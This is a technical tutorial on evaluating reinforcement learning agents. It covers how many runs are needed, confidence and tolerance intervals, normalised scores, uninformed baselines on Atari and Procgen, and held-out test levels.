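A small number of training runs can easily miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues studied DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of training runs end very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes the average too high and the interval too narrow. The bootstrap can't fix this because it only resamples the runs already collected. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. A more conservative type of interval contained the true mean with ten runs, but it was so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm could take 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

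They recommend using the bootstrap by default, looking at the distribution of run scores, and not concluding from a few similar runs that a method is reliable. For example, if all of five runs succeed, a true failure rate as high as 45% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. The limit falls to 26% for ten successful runs and about 10% for 30.

Patterson and colleagues also recommend tolerance intervals, which show how much individual agents vary by estimating the range that contains a chosen share of the agents a method produces, say 90%. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, this range doesn't shrink towards a point as runs accumulate. To compute a 90% tolerance interval, the evaluator takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the run scores and widens that range to allow for the limited number of runs. Without assumptions about the distribution of scores, the evaluator needs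 at least 46 runs for 95% confidence, even if the interval stretches from the worst run to the best.

A confidence interval for the mean return shows how precisely the mean is known, not how much individual agents vary. On Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, 1,000 DQN agents had an average return of about −425. Most scored around −450, and some around −250. A narrow confidence interval around −425 would be correct for the mean, but a user who trained one agent would probably get a return outside it.

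### Summarising many tasks

Benchmarks often combine dozens of games with different scoring systems, so researchers normalise each return by setting a chosen low reference to 0 and a chosen high reference to 1. On Atari, these references are usually the scores of a random policy and a human player. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, this gives $MN$ normalised scores $x_{m,n}$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends three tools for such results. One of them, the stratified bootstrap, resamples runs separately within each task. The evaluator draws $N$ runs with replacement from each task's $N$ runs, computes the summary statistic over all tasks, and repeats this thousands of times to get a confidence interval. Every resample contains $N$ runs from every task, so the interval covers uncertainty about training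 runs on these tasks, but not about which tasks the benchmark's designers chose.

The interquartile mean is a summary statistic that ignores extreme scores. The evaluator sorts all $MN$ scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 8, it is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0}{4} = 0.6 .$$

The ordinary mean is 1.45, mostly because of the 8. The median also resists outliers, but it uses only the middle of the distribution and needs more runs to become stable.

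A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that score above $\tau$, averaged over tasks. If $k_m(\tau)$ of the $N$ runs on task $m$ score above $\tau$, then

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{k_1(\tau) + \dots + k_M(\tau)}{MN} .$$

For the eight scores above, $\hat F(0.5)$ is 0.5 and $\hat F(1)$ is 0.25. If one method's curve is never below another's and is higher somewhere, that method has at least as large a share of runs above every threshold. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the score one cares about. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) extends the profile to average over randomly drawn training settings as well as seeds. Its curves, based on roughly 27,000 training runs, estimate how likely a method is to work without tuning.

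Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools on Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, where most earlier papers had used three to five runs, then drew smaller sets from those runs to see what a typical study would have found. Reliable medians took about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. When one algorithm was constructed to be 25% better than another, detecting the difference with the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still have medians 20% apart. The interquartile mean required far fewer runs than the median.

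Small samples also biased the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. Some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published scores.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice when failures matter. If the 0 in the example above were −50, the interquartile mean would still be 0.6. Patterson and colleagues found rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of environments, where trivial and impossible games would otherwise distort the average. When reliability is part of the claim, a performance profile or the worst individual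 runs should be reported too.

### The cost of enough runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that rigorous benchmarking takes more computing than most researchers have. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments, treated the results as the truth, and simulated smaller studies. When every environment counted equally, bootstrap intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Even then, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Prominent papers have used one, three or five runs, so meeting this standard would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on benchmark scores alone as evidence for an algorithm, and should supplement them with less computationally demanding experiments designed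 to explain why it works.

Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic, because they found that confidence intervals had good coverage with as few as ten runs per game. But the two studies set different standards. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which is sensitive to rare failures, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. They were also trying to rank the algorithms, some of which performed almost equally well.

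Showing that a trained agent beats a random policy often takes only a few training runs. If trained agents average 8 with a standard deviation of 1 across runs, and the random policy averages 3, five runs are enough. Five would be too few if the agents averaged 3.5, or if the evaluator wanted to rule out rare failures.

For comparisons between two methods, a standard formula gives the number of runs each one needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of run scores and $\Delta$ the true difference,

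$$K \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

The sum $z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta$ is about 2.8 for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If run scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each method needs about 16 runs to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 98 for a 2-point gain.

The required number of runs depends on $\sigma^2$, so reducing $\sigma$ can help more than adding runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, describes an experiment in which storing model weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third and the required runs from 56 to about 7. Bjorck and colleagues traced much of the variation in their tasks to runs that failed early and never recovered. By stabilising the networks, they cut the average standard deviation across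 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. These modifications change the method, though, so the results don't describe the original one.

### Seed noise in language models

Reinforcement learning of language models usually starts from a model that already works, and several recent studies report little variation between runs. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to find elements on a computer screen three times from the same checkpoint. The best and worst runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and all of this variation came from training because the evaluation was deterministic. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding models with 32 billion parameters had standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less, and models with 7 billion had 0.7 to 1.0. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent that uses software tools had success rates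 of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%.

Each of these estimates rests on three runs per setting, which is very few for measuring a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. *PRIOR* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.19 points after reinforcement learning from one starting model and 1.08 from another. If the true values were equal, three runs each would still produce a ratio at least that large about 6% of the time.

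Runs that start from the same checkpoint also leave out any variation from earlier training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek using supervised fine-tuning, which often comes before reinforcement learning. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any of the differences between data sets and recipes that they had been trying to explain. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points. A claim about a whole training pipeline therefore requires repeating the earlier stages too.

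Evaluation adds its own noise when a model samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine fixed models 20 times each. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest where each of the 30 questions counts for 3.3 percentage points, accuracy varied by up to 15% between evaluation seeds.

The observed spread between runs includes both this evaluation noise and differences in the agents' true quality. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two with the law of total variance. The variance of a score equals the average variance from re-evaluating a fixed agent plus the variance of true quality between agents. If run scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and each has an evaluation standard error of 0.8, the estimated standard deviation of true quality is $\sqrt{1.2^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.9$ points. More questions or repeated answers can reduce only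 the evaluation noise.

### The difference from a baseline on the same levels

To find out whether an agent does better than an uninformed baseline, the evaluator should run both on the same levels and compute an interval for the difference. Let $A_\ell$ be the agent's mean return on level $\ell$ and $B_\ell$ the baseline's. For one trained agent, the interval is

$$\bar D \pm t\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt L}, \qquad D_\ell = A_\ell - B_\ell ,$$

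where $\bar D$ is the mean of the $L$ differences and $s_D$ their standard deviation.

Pairing helps when the same levels are easy or hard for both policies. The variance of the difference between their returns is $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the returns across levels. If both standard deviations are 3 and the correlation is 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.9. With separate sets of levels, it would be 4.2, and the evaluator would need five times as many levels for the same precision. If the agent gets the same return on every level, the covariance term $\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$ is zero and pairing doesn't help.

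Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a weaker test than computing an interval for the difference. Suppose an agent scores 5.6 and a baseline 5.0, each with a standard error of 0.2. Their 95% intervals, 5.2 to 6.0 and 4.6 to 5.4, overlap. But even without pairing, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.05 to 1.15, which excludes zero.

To test a claim about a training method, the evaluator first averages the differences over levels for each run. Suppose agents from five runs beat a random policy by 4.1, 3.6, 4.4, 2.2 and 3.9 points on the same 500 held-out mazes. The mean advantage is 3.64, with a standard error of 0.38, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 4.7. If the first agent's differences have a standard deviation of 4 across mazes, its own interval is much narrower, from about 3.7 to 4.5. That interval applies only to the first agent and can't be used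 to estimate the advantage of the fourth, which is only 2.2.

The interval for the method applies only to these 500 mazes. To extend it to new mazes from the same generator, the evaluator adds the variance due to the choice of mazes. If the average advantage of the five agents varies between mazes with a standard deviation of 2, the added variance is $2^2/500 = 0.008$, which raises the standard error from 0.38 to 0.39. With only 20 mazes, the standard error would be 0.59. With many runs and mazes, the evaluator can instead bootstrap both and keep the agents' and the baseline's returns on each maze together.

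A random policy needs no training, so the evaluator can easily run enough episodes to make the noise in its average score negligible. A blind policy has to be trained, so a claim that the method beats it has to account for variation between the blind policy's training runs as well as between the method's.

Sharing training seeds between two learned methods reduces noise in their comparison less dependably than sharing levels. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that began with the same network weights and the same early experience. Language models that start from the same checkpoint may behave differently. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a small model with two methods on the same three seeds. The methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points across seeds, but the differences between the two methods (2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points) had a standard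 deviation of only 0.17. Unrelated runs would typically have given about 0.76.

If the policy and the environment draw from the same random number generator, two policies that use different amounts of randomness will receive different levels even with the same seed, so their results will no longer be paired. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment. They also prefer an interval for the difference to a significance test, because it shows the size of the advantage. With enough levels, an agent that beats a random policy by 0.02 points out of 10 will pass a significance test, though it has learned almost nothing useful.

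## Choosing random and other uninformed baselines

An agent can beat a random policy by a wide margin and still do worse than a policy that repeats one action. Evaluators usually need several baselines because each one measures a different way of scoring without skill.

### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | How it acts | What a clear lead over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random actions | Picks every action with equal probability at each step | The task pays for almost any activity |
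| One constant action | Repeats the same action | One good action earns the score |
| Constant action with 5% noise | Repeats one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random | One good action earns the score, with some variation to avoid getting stuck |
| Doing nothing | Takes the action that has no effect | The reward comes from waiting or from avoiding penalties |
| Blind trained policy | Does whatever training finds without observations | A fixed habit earns the score |
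| Random network weights | Reacts to observations through an untrained network | An arbitrary reaction to observations solves the task |
| Random search over simple policies | Improves a small policy by trying random changes | A much simpler policy or method would do as well |

Doing nothing is a special case of always taking the same action, but it is worth testing separately because many tasks reward survival or punish mistakes. For a language-model agent, doing nothing can mean submitting an empty answer.

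Policies found by random search and networks with random weights both receive observations, so they aren't uninformed baselines. They are more useful for judging whether a benchmark is hard than for judging a particular agent.

### Thirty-seven simple policies on Atari

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the standard software for training agents on Atari games and compared learning agents with simple policies on 55 of them. The joystick and button allow 18 actions, so the simple policies were one random policy, 18 policies that each repeat a single action, and 18 that do the same with 5% noise. The learning agents used five versions of Sarsa(λ), which differed in how they turned the screen or the console's memory into features. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 test episodes, and the scores are averages over 30 training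 runs. For some games, the paper also reports the average score over five episodes of a person who had never played Atari before.

| Game | Random | Best constant | Best constant with 5% noise | Best learner | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 665 | 156 |
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 987 | 620 |
| Boxing | −1 | −25 | −10 | 44 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6,459 | 6,087 |
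| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3,365 | 820 |
| Freeway | 0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 | – |
| Road Runner | 36 | 900 | 858 | 68 | – |
| Asteroids | 1,527 | 140 | 540 | 907 | – |
| Tennis | −24 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | – |
| Journey Escape | −18,202 | 0 | −10,694 | −8,441 | – |

The best learner outscored all the simple policies in 40 of the 55 games. In Seaquest, it scored 665 points, far above the random policy's 108, but a policy that ignores the screen and repeats one action 95% of the time scored 451, almost three times the human's score. In Asterix, repeating a single action scored 650, compared with the human's 620.

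The strongest baseline varies from game to game. Adding noise to a constant action nearly triples the score in Seaquest and nearly halves it in Asterix. In Boxing, random actions beat every constant policy, with or without noise, and in Asteroids they also beat every learner.

In Tennis, Journey Escape and the basketball game Double Dunk, the best policy was not to play. Losing points reduces reward, and a player who never serves loses none. All five learners scored between −0.1 and −0.2 in Tennis, far above the random policy's −24 but slightly below the 0 that an agent gets by doing nothing. Comparing them only with the random policy would therefore exaggerate the gain from training. Bellemare and colleagues note that an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win any points in Tennis, while simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing them.

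In 13 games in their full results, the best learner beat the random policy but lost to a constant or nearly constant one, which a comparison with the random policy alone would not have shown. In Road Runner, for example, the learner scored 68 points, almost twice the random score but less than a tenth of the score from repeating one action.

The noisy constant policy is a particularly good test of these learners because they also took a random action 5% of the time while exploring. A learner that had only learned to prefer one action would behave much like this baseline.

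These learners used simple hand-designed features, and today's agents play most of these games far better. But the baseline scores still show which results an agent can reach with little skill.

### Running a baseline under the agent's conditions

The simplest way to get a fair comparison is to use the agent's own evaluation code and replace only the function that chooses the action. The baseline then has the same levels, time limit and number of steps per action as the agent, and is scored with the same raw reward. The evaluator resets the environment with each level's seed, gets an action from the baseline whenever the agent would choose one, and records the return when the episode ends. The random policy needs a random number generator separate from the environment's.

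The Atari comparison did not fully meet this standard, because the learners chose an action every five frames but the random policy chose one on every frame. Suppose a game moves the player one pixel left or right per frame. After 500 frames of independent random choices, the player is typically about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ pixels from the start. If each choice lasts five frames, there are 100 choices of five pixels each, and the typical distance is $5\sqrt{100} = 50$ pixels. Whether moving farther helps depends on the game, so the published random scores may be too low or too high for a comparison with those learners.

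A random baseline's score also depends on which actions it can choose. If a maze accepts 15 commands but only four of them move the player, a uniform random policy moves on about 27% of its steps. A random policy restricted to those four commands moves on every step and reaches many more cells before time runs out. The baseline should use the same action set as the agent, or the evaluator should report baseline results for both sets.

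When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a uniform random policy draws each one from the whole permitted range. Henderson, Romoff and Pineau (2018), in *Where Did My Optimum Go?*, ran this policy for 100 episodes on each of five simulated robots. It averaged 17 on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and −272 on HalfCheetah. The score of an agent at the start of training can't replace this baseline, because it may be much lower. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with one optimiser at its lowest learning rate averaged −743 with one algorithm and −788 with another. These agents had probably changed little from their initial policies, so an agent could improve by about 500 points early in training and still only match the random policy.

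A random score can also depend on an event too rare to observe. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, present a collection of small diagnostic tasks that includes Deep Sea, a grid with $N$ rows. The agent moves down one row per step, and it gets a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time. Each move to the right costs $0.01/N$. A random policy collects the reward with probability $2^{-N}$, so its expected return is

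$$2^{-N} - 0.005 .$$

For $N = 10$, this is about −0.004, and only one episode in 1,024 earns the reward. For $N = 50$, no feasible test would record a success, so calculating the score is better than measuring it. Going left every time returns 0, which is slightly better than acting at random. Repeating one action doesn't reliably take the agent either way, because the action that means "right" is chosen at random for each cell.

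A constant baseline repeats one action, which the evaluator has to choose. If the evaluator tries all 18 Atari actions and reports the highest score, that score can be too high because it may be partly luck. The same problem arises when reporting the best of 20 checkpoints. It doesn't arise for constant policies on the original Atari software, where each one gets the same score every time. If the environment has noise or varying levels, the evaluator should choose the action on training levels, then measure its return in new episodes on the same held-out levels used to test the agent.

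For a blind policy, the evaluator replaces each observation with a constant before it reaches the network, then trains the network with the same algorithm, number of steps and amount of tuning as the agent. The evaluator also has to decide whether to keep any other inputs, such as a clock or a record of past rewards. These can reveal a lot about the task, and keeping them changes what the comparison measures.

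### Normalised scores and where they fail

For a return $G$, a low reference $L$ and a high reference $H$, the normalised score is

$$z = \frac{G - L}{H - L} .$$

Atari scores are usually normalized against a random policy and a human player, so a $z$ of 1 means human level, often written as 100%. The formula works as intended in H.E.R.O., where the human's 6,087 points are far above the random policy's 712, and the best learner's 6,459 points become 107%.

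Seaquest is different because the human beginner scored only 48 points more than the random policy. The best learner's normalised score is

$$\frac{665 - 108}{156 - 108} \approx 11.6 ,$$

or about 1,160% of human level. The noisy constant policy gets 715% without looking at the screen. In Asterix, the constant action reaches 109%, which a careless reader might call superhuman play.

A small range also magnifies errors in the reference scores. The human score in Seaquest is an average of five episodes. The learner's result would have been about 820% if that score had been 20 points higher, and about 1,990% if it had been 20 points lower.

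In Boxing, the human did slightly worse than the random policy, so the range is negative and the formula reverses the ranking. The best learner's 44 points become

$$\frac{44 - (-1)}{-2 - (-1)} = -45 ,$$

or −4,500%. An agent that scored 60 would get −6,100%, and one that lost by 20 points would get +1,900%. Rounding makes things worse. The detailed results give the random score as −1.5 rather than −1, and with that value the best learner's score doubles to about −9,100%.

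One solution is to choose a better high reference. Osband and colleagues use the best possible performance, which they can calculate for their small tasks, so random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1. They also use the random policy to set pass marks. In one task, the agent sees a signal at the start and has to repeat it at the end, earning 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Random guessing averages 0, which is 1 below the optimum. To pass, an agent's average shortfall must be less than 75% of the shortfall from random guessing, so it must answer correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

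When the optimum is unknown, the low and high references can come from a set of baselines. Bellemare and colleagues set $L$ to the worst of their 37 simple policies and $H$ to the best. An agent that scores above 1 has beaten all of them, and the share of games where this happens is a useful summary. But the range from $L$ to $H$ can still be tiny. In Zaxxon, the simple policies score between 0 and 2, so the best learner's 3,365 points become a normalized score of about 1,680. That game alone made one of the five learners look much better on average than the others.

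They also tried using the worst and best of the five learners as references. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it removes any link to real skill. In Venture, the best learner scored 1.0 for 66 points, although no learner came close to human performance.

Before normalising, the evaluator should check that $H$ is clearly above $L$, given the uncertainty in both. If it isn't, the evaluator should leave the game out of the average and give only its raw scores. For every game, the report should include the raw scores of the agent and both references, so that readers can see how large the range is.

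### Why Procgen sets its zero with a blind policy

Cobbe and colleagues wanted a normalized score of zero on Procgen to mark what is "trivially achievable" in each game, so they set it at the return of their blind policy. This baseline is usually stricter than a random policy.

Procgen's standard agents see one frame at a time and have no memory. If the blind policy had the same design, it received identical input at every step, so its probabilities for the 15 actions could not change from step to step. Training could only adjust this fixed mixture of actions. Uniform random play is one such mixture, and so is always repeating one action, with or without noise. If training found the best mixture, the blind policy would score at least as well as all of these baselines. A blind policy with memory could do better, because it could learn a timed sequence of moves.

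In CoinRun, the blind policy scored 5 and the maximum is 10. The player starts on the far left and has to reach a coin on the far right, past pits, saws and enemies. The coin pays 10 and ends the level, so an average of 5 means that the blind policy collected it in about half of the levels. A policy that mostly runs right and jumps may well get that far without seeing anything. An agent that averages 5 therefore has a normalised score of 0, although it gets half of the available reward. An agent that averages 7.5 gets

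$$\frac{7.5 - 5}{10 - 5} = 0.5 .$$

The raw score that counts as zero also depends on the difficulty setting. In FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects, the blind policy scored 5 on the hard setting and −1.5 on the easy one. A raw score of 5 therefore normalizes to 0 on the hard setting and 0.19 on the easy one. An evaluator who changes the levels has to measure the blind policy's score again.

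The published constants work well for putting 16 games on one scale, but an evaluator can't use them to show that an agent has narrowly beaten a blind policy. All of the low references are multiples of 0.5, so they are probably rounded, and they have no error bars. An agent that averages 5.2 in CoinRun might be no better than a blind one. To find out, the evaluator has to train several blind policies and test them on the agent's levels. A random policy's score has to be measured separately, as Keshari did for Procgen in 2026.

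### Testing whether a benchmark is hard

An agent that beats every blind policy may still have solved an easy task. One way to check is to test untrained networks on the same task. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this for five classic control tasks. For each of three small network designs, they drew the weights of 10,000 networks at random from a normal distribution and tested each in 20 episodes, without any learning.

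On CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks averaged over 195 out of 200, which counts as solving the task. If a share $p$ of random networks succeeds, the chance that at least one of $N$ does is

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

With $p = 0.03$, trying 33 networks yields one success on average, and trying 100 gives a 95% chance of at least one. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too easy for testing sophisticated algorithms. An agent that solves it has beaten the random policy, but many arbitrary networks would beat that policy too.

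The other tasks were harder. For each, the table gives the best average score among the networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) and the score at which people consider the task solved.

| Task | Best of the random networks | Solved at |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 195 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 96 | 90 |
| Mountain Car, three actions | −120 | −110 |
| Acrobot | −76 | −60 |
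| Pendulum | −635 | −140 |

On the continuous version of Mountain Car, at least one network passed the mark, but fewer than one in 1,000 did. A best score also probably overstates how well the network performs, because it is the highest of thousands of 20-episode averages. The share of networks that pass is a better measure of difficulty, and retesting those networks would show how many really solve the task. The method works best with small networks, and Oller and colleagues note that games with visual input are harder to test this way because they seem to need large ones.

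Random search goes further and improves the policy as it goes along. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used it to train linear policies, which compute each action as a weighted sum of the observations, to control simulated robots. The algorithm starts with all weights $M$ at zero. It then draws $N$ random changes $\delta_k$, runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, and shifts the weights towards whichever did better:

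$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\bigr]\,\delta_k .$$

Here $r$ is the return of an episode, $\nu$ the size of the trial changes, $\alpha$ the step size and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the returns in that round. The strongest versions also rescale the observations and ignore the least promising changes.

This method matched or beat deep reinforcement learning on several standard tasks. After a million steps of simulation, it reached 3,047 on Hopper, compared with about 2,300 for PPO, a widely used deep method. On the two-legged Walker2d, it reached only 894, while PPO reached about 3,500. These scores are averages over three training runs, with settings tuned on the same three random seeds. When Mania and colleagues ran the method with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

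These results show that a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a complex network or algorithm was necessary. They don't show that the tasks require no skill, since the linear policies did learn to run and hop. Oller and colleagues object to calling a method "random search" if it learns from its trials, and suggest "randomized search" instead. Because the method learns, its success is weaker evidence that a task is easy than the success of untrained networks would be.

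Mania and colleagues also found that standing still was a strong policy on Humanoid, a simulated human body that is supposed to walk. The reward includes 5 points for every time step in which the body hasn't fallen, so standing for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Earlier papers had measured progress by how soon an agent reached 2,500 or 5,280 points. An agent could reach 2,500 without walking, and 5,280 is barely above the score for standing. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead. A do-nothing baseline wouldn't reveal this problem because the body has to use its joints to stay upright. When a task rewards something other than its main goal, evaluators need a baseline that does only the other thing, such as a policy trained to stand.

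### Why random actions are not a uniform zero

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects to using random actions as a common reference because the harm they do can depend on the environment. In the building game Minecraft, a random player would hardly change the world, so the result would be only slightly worse than having no player. In other environments, random actions could cause severe damage. The paper therefore uses the outcome without an agent as the line between helpful and harmful performance.

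The Atari results contain real examples. Suppose an evaluator uses the random policy as the low reference and, as the high one, a planning program that Bellemare and colleagues allowed to simulate future moves. In Journey Escape, the planner scored 7,683 and the random policy −18,202. Refusing to play scores 0, so its normalised score is

$$\frac{0 + 18{,}202}{7{,}683 + 18{,}202} \approx 0.70 .$$

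In Kung-Fu Master, the planner scored 48,855 and the random policy 488. Doing nothing also scores 0 in this game, but its normalised score is −0.01. The same inactive policy therefore appears 70% as good as the planner in one game and worse than random in the other, and its average over both games would be 0.35.

The random policy is still useful despite this objection, because its score, however bad, helps an evaluator tell whether a task rewards almost any behaviour. But a random policy that wrecks the environment is too weak a baseline for judging whether deploying an agent is better than not deploying it. For that, the evaluator should compare the agent with what happens in its absence. In a game, that is usually the same as doing nothing, but in a workplace other people may carry on with the task, and the baseline should then include their results.

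## Building a set of unseen tasks

An agent that has memorised routes through its training mazes beats every uninformed baseline on those mazes, so the evaluator also needs tasks the agent has not seen. Atari researchers have often added randomness to the training tasks instead, which is easier but detects only the crudest memorisation.

### Why noise is not enough

The original Atari software is deterministic, and an algorithm called the Brute exploits this. It keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried, follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Machado and colleagues report that the Brute outscored the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games.

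They introduced sticky actions to defeat such methods. At each step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A plan with ten changes of action therefore has a $0.75^{10}$, or 6%, chance of running exactly on schedule. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. The table's last column gives the random policy's scores from Bellemare and colleagues' tests, which had no sticky actions.

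| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 288 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 435 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 156 |

In all five games, sticky actions reduced the Brute to roughly the level of random play, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Some other kinds of noise are less effective. For example, many researchers start each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, but the game is deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well.

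Neural networks can also memorise, even with sticky actions. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in mazes where the best possible return was 2.1. The agents reached 2.1 on their training mazes, whether they trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. On new mazes, the best agents with a convolutional network (a type designed for images) averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

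The experimenters tested the agents on their training mazes again with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. The agents that had failed on new mazes still scored highly. Even at other levels of stickiness, the test barely distinguished agents trained on 10 mazes from agents trained on 10,000. The likely reason is that a network that sees the maze, unlike the Brute, doesn't depend on an exact history. It can store a good move for each position, so if a repeated action carries it one cell too far, it probably has a good move stored for that cell too.

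Noise can still be useful during training. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, making some actions random improved scores on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried. But they could measure that improvement only by testing on levels the agents hadn't seen.

### Five distances from training

A good score on held-out tasks supports a broader claim when those tasks differ more from the training tasks.

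| Test tasks | What they share with training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds within a known level | The level itself | The agent copes with other starting positions and other luck in that level |
| New levels from the same generator | The generator and its settings | The agent can handle the kind of level this generator makes |
| Changed parameters | The rules and the general layout | The agent tolerates these changes, over the range tested |
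| Levels from a different generator, or designed by hand | The rules of the game | The agent's skill doesn't depend on the habits of one generator |
| Different games | The controls and the form of the observations | The policy, or the training method, works beyond the games used to develop it |

Failures are harder to interpret when the unseen tasks differ more from the training tasks. An agent that fails on new levels from the same generator has probably overfitted, but one that fails in a different game may lack a skill that its training never required.

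The first two rows are easy to confuse because a seed sets only the starting position in some simulators but determines the whole level in others. Even when it determines the level, a new seed doesn't guarantee a new level. For example, mazes of three by three cells with exactly one route between any two cells have only 192 possible layouts, so a thousand training seeds would probably cover nearly all of them. With four by four cells, there are 100,352 layouts.

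Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap for agents trained on $N$ seeds and tested on $M$ others. If $G(s)$ is the return of an episode that starts from state $s$, the gap is

$$E_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(s_i^{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G(s_j^{\text{test}}) .$$

Each seed determines one starting state, and the paper always uses 100 test seeds. If the policy or the environment is random, $G(s)$ should be an average over several episodes. When the evaluator tests the agent on every training seed, only the second average depends on which seeds were drawn.

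### How many training levels agents need

On simple tasks, a few seeds can be enough. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained a simulated robot arm to throw a ball into a box whose position depended on the seed. With five training seeds, the agent generalised to new positions. When they added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, there was a generalisation gap even with 100 seeds.

Video games with generated levels need many more. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and they repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn training sets. They then tested each agent for 10,000 episodes without further learning. Agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, so a score of 100 means the agent reached it in every episode.

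| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
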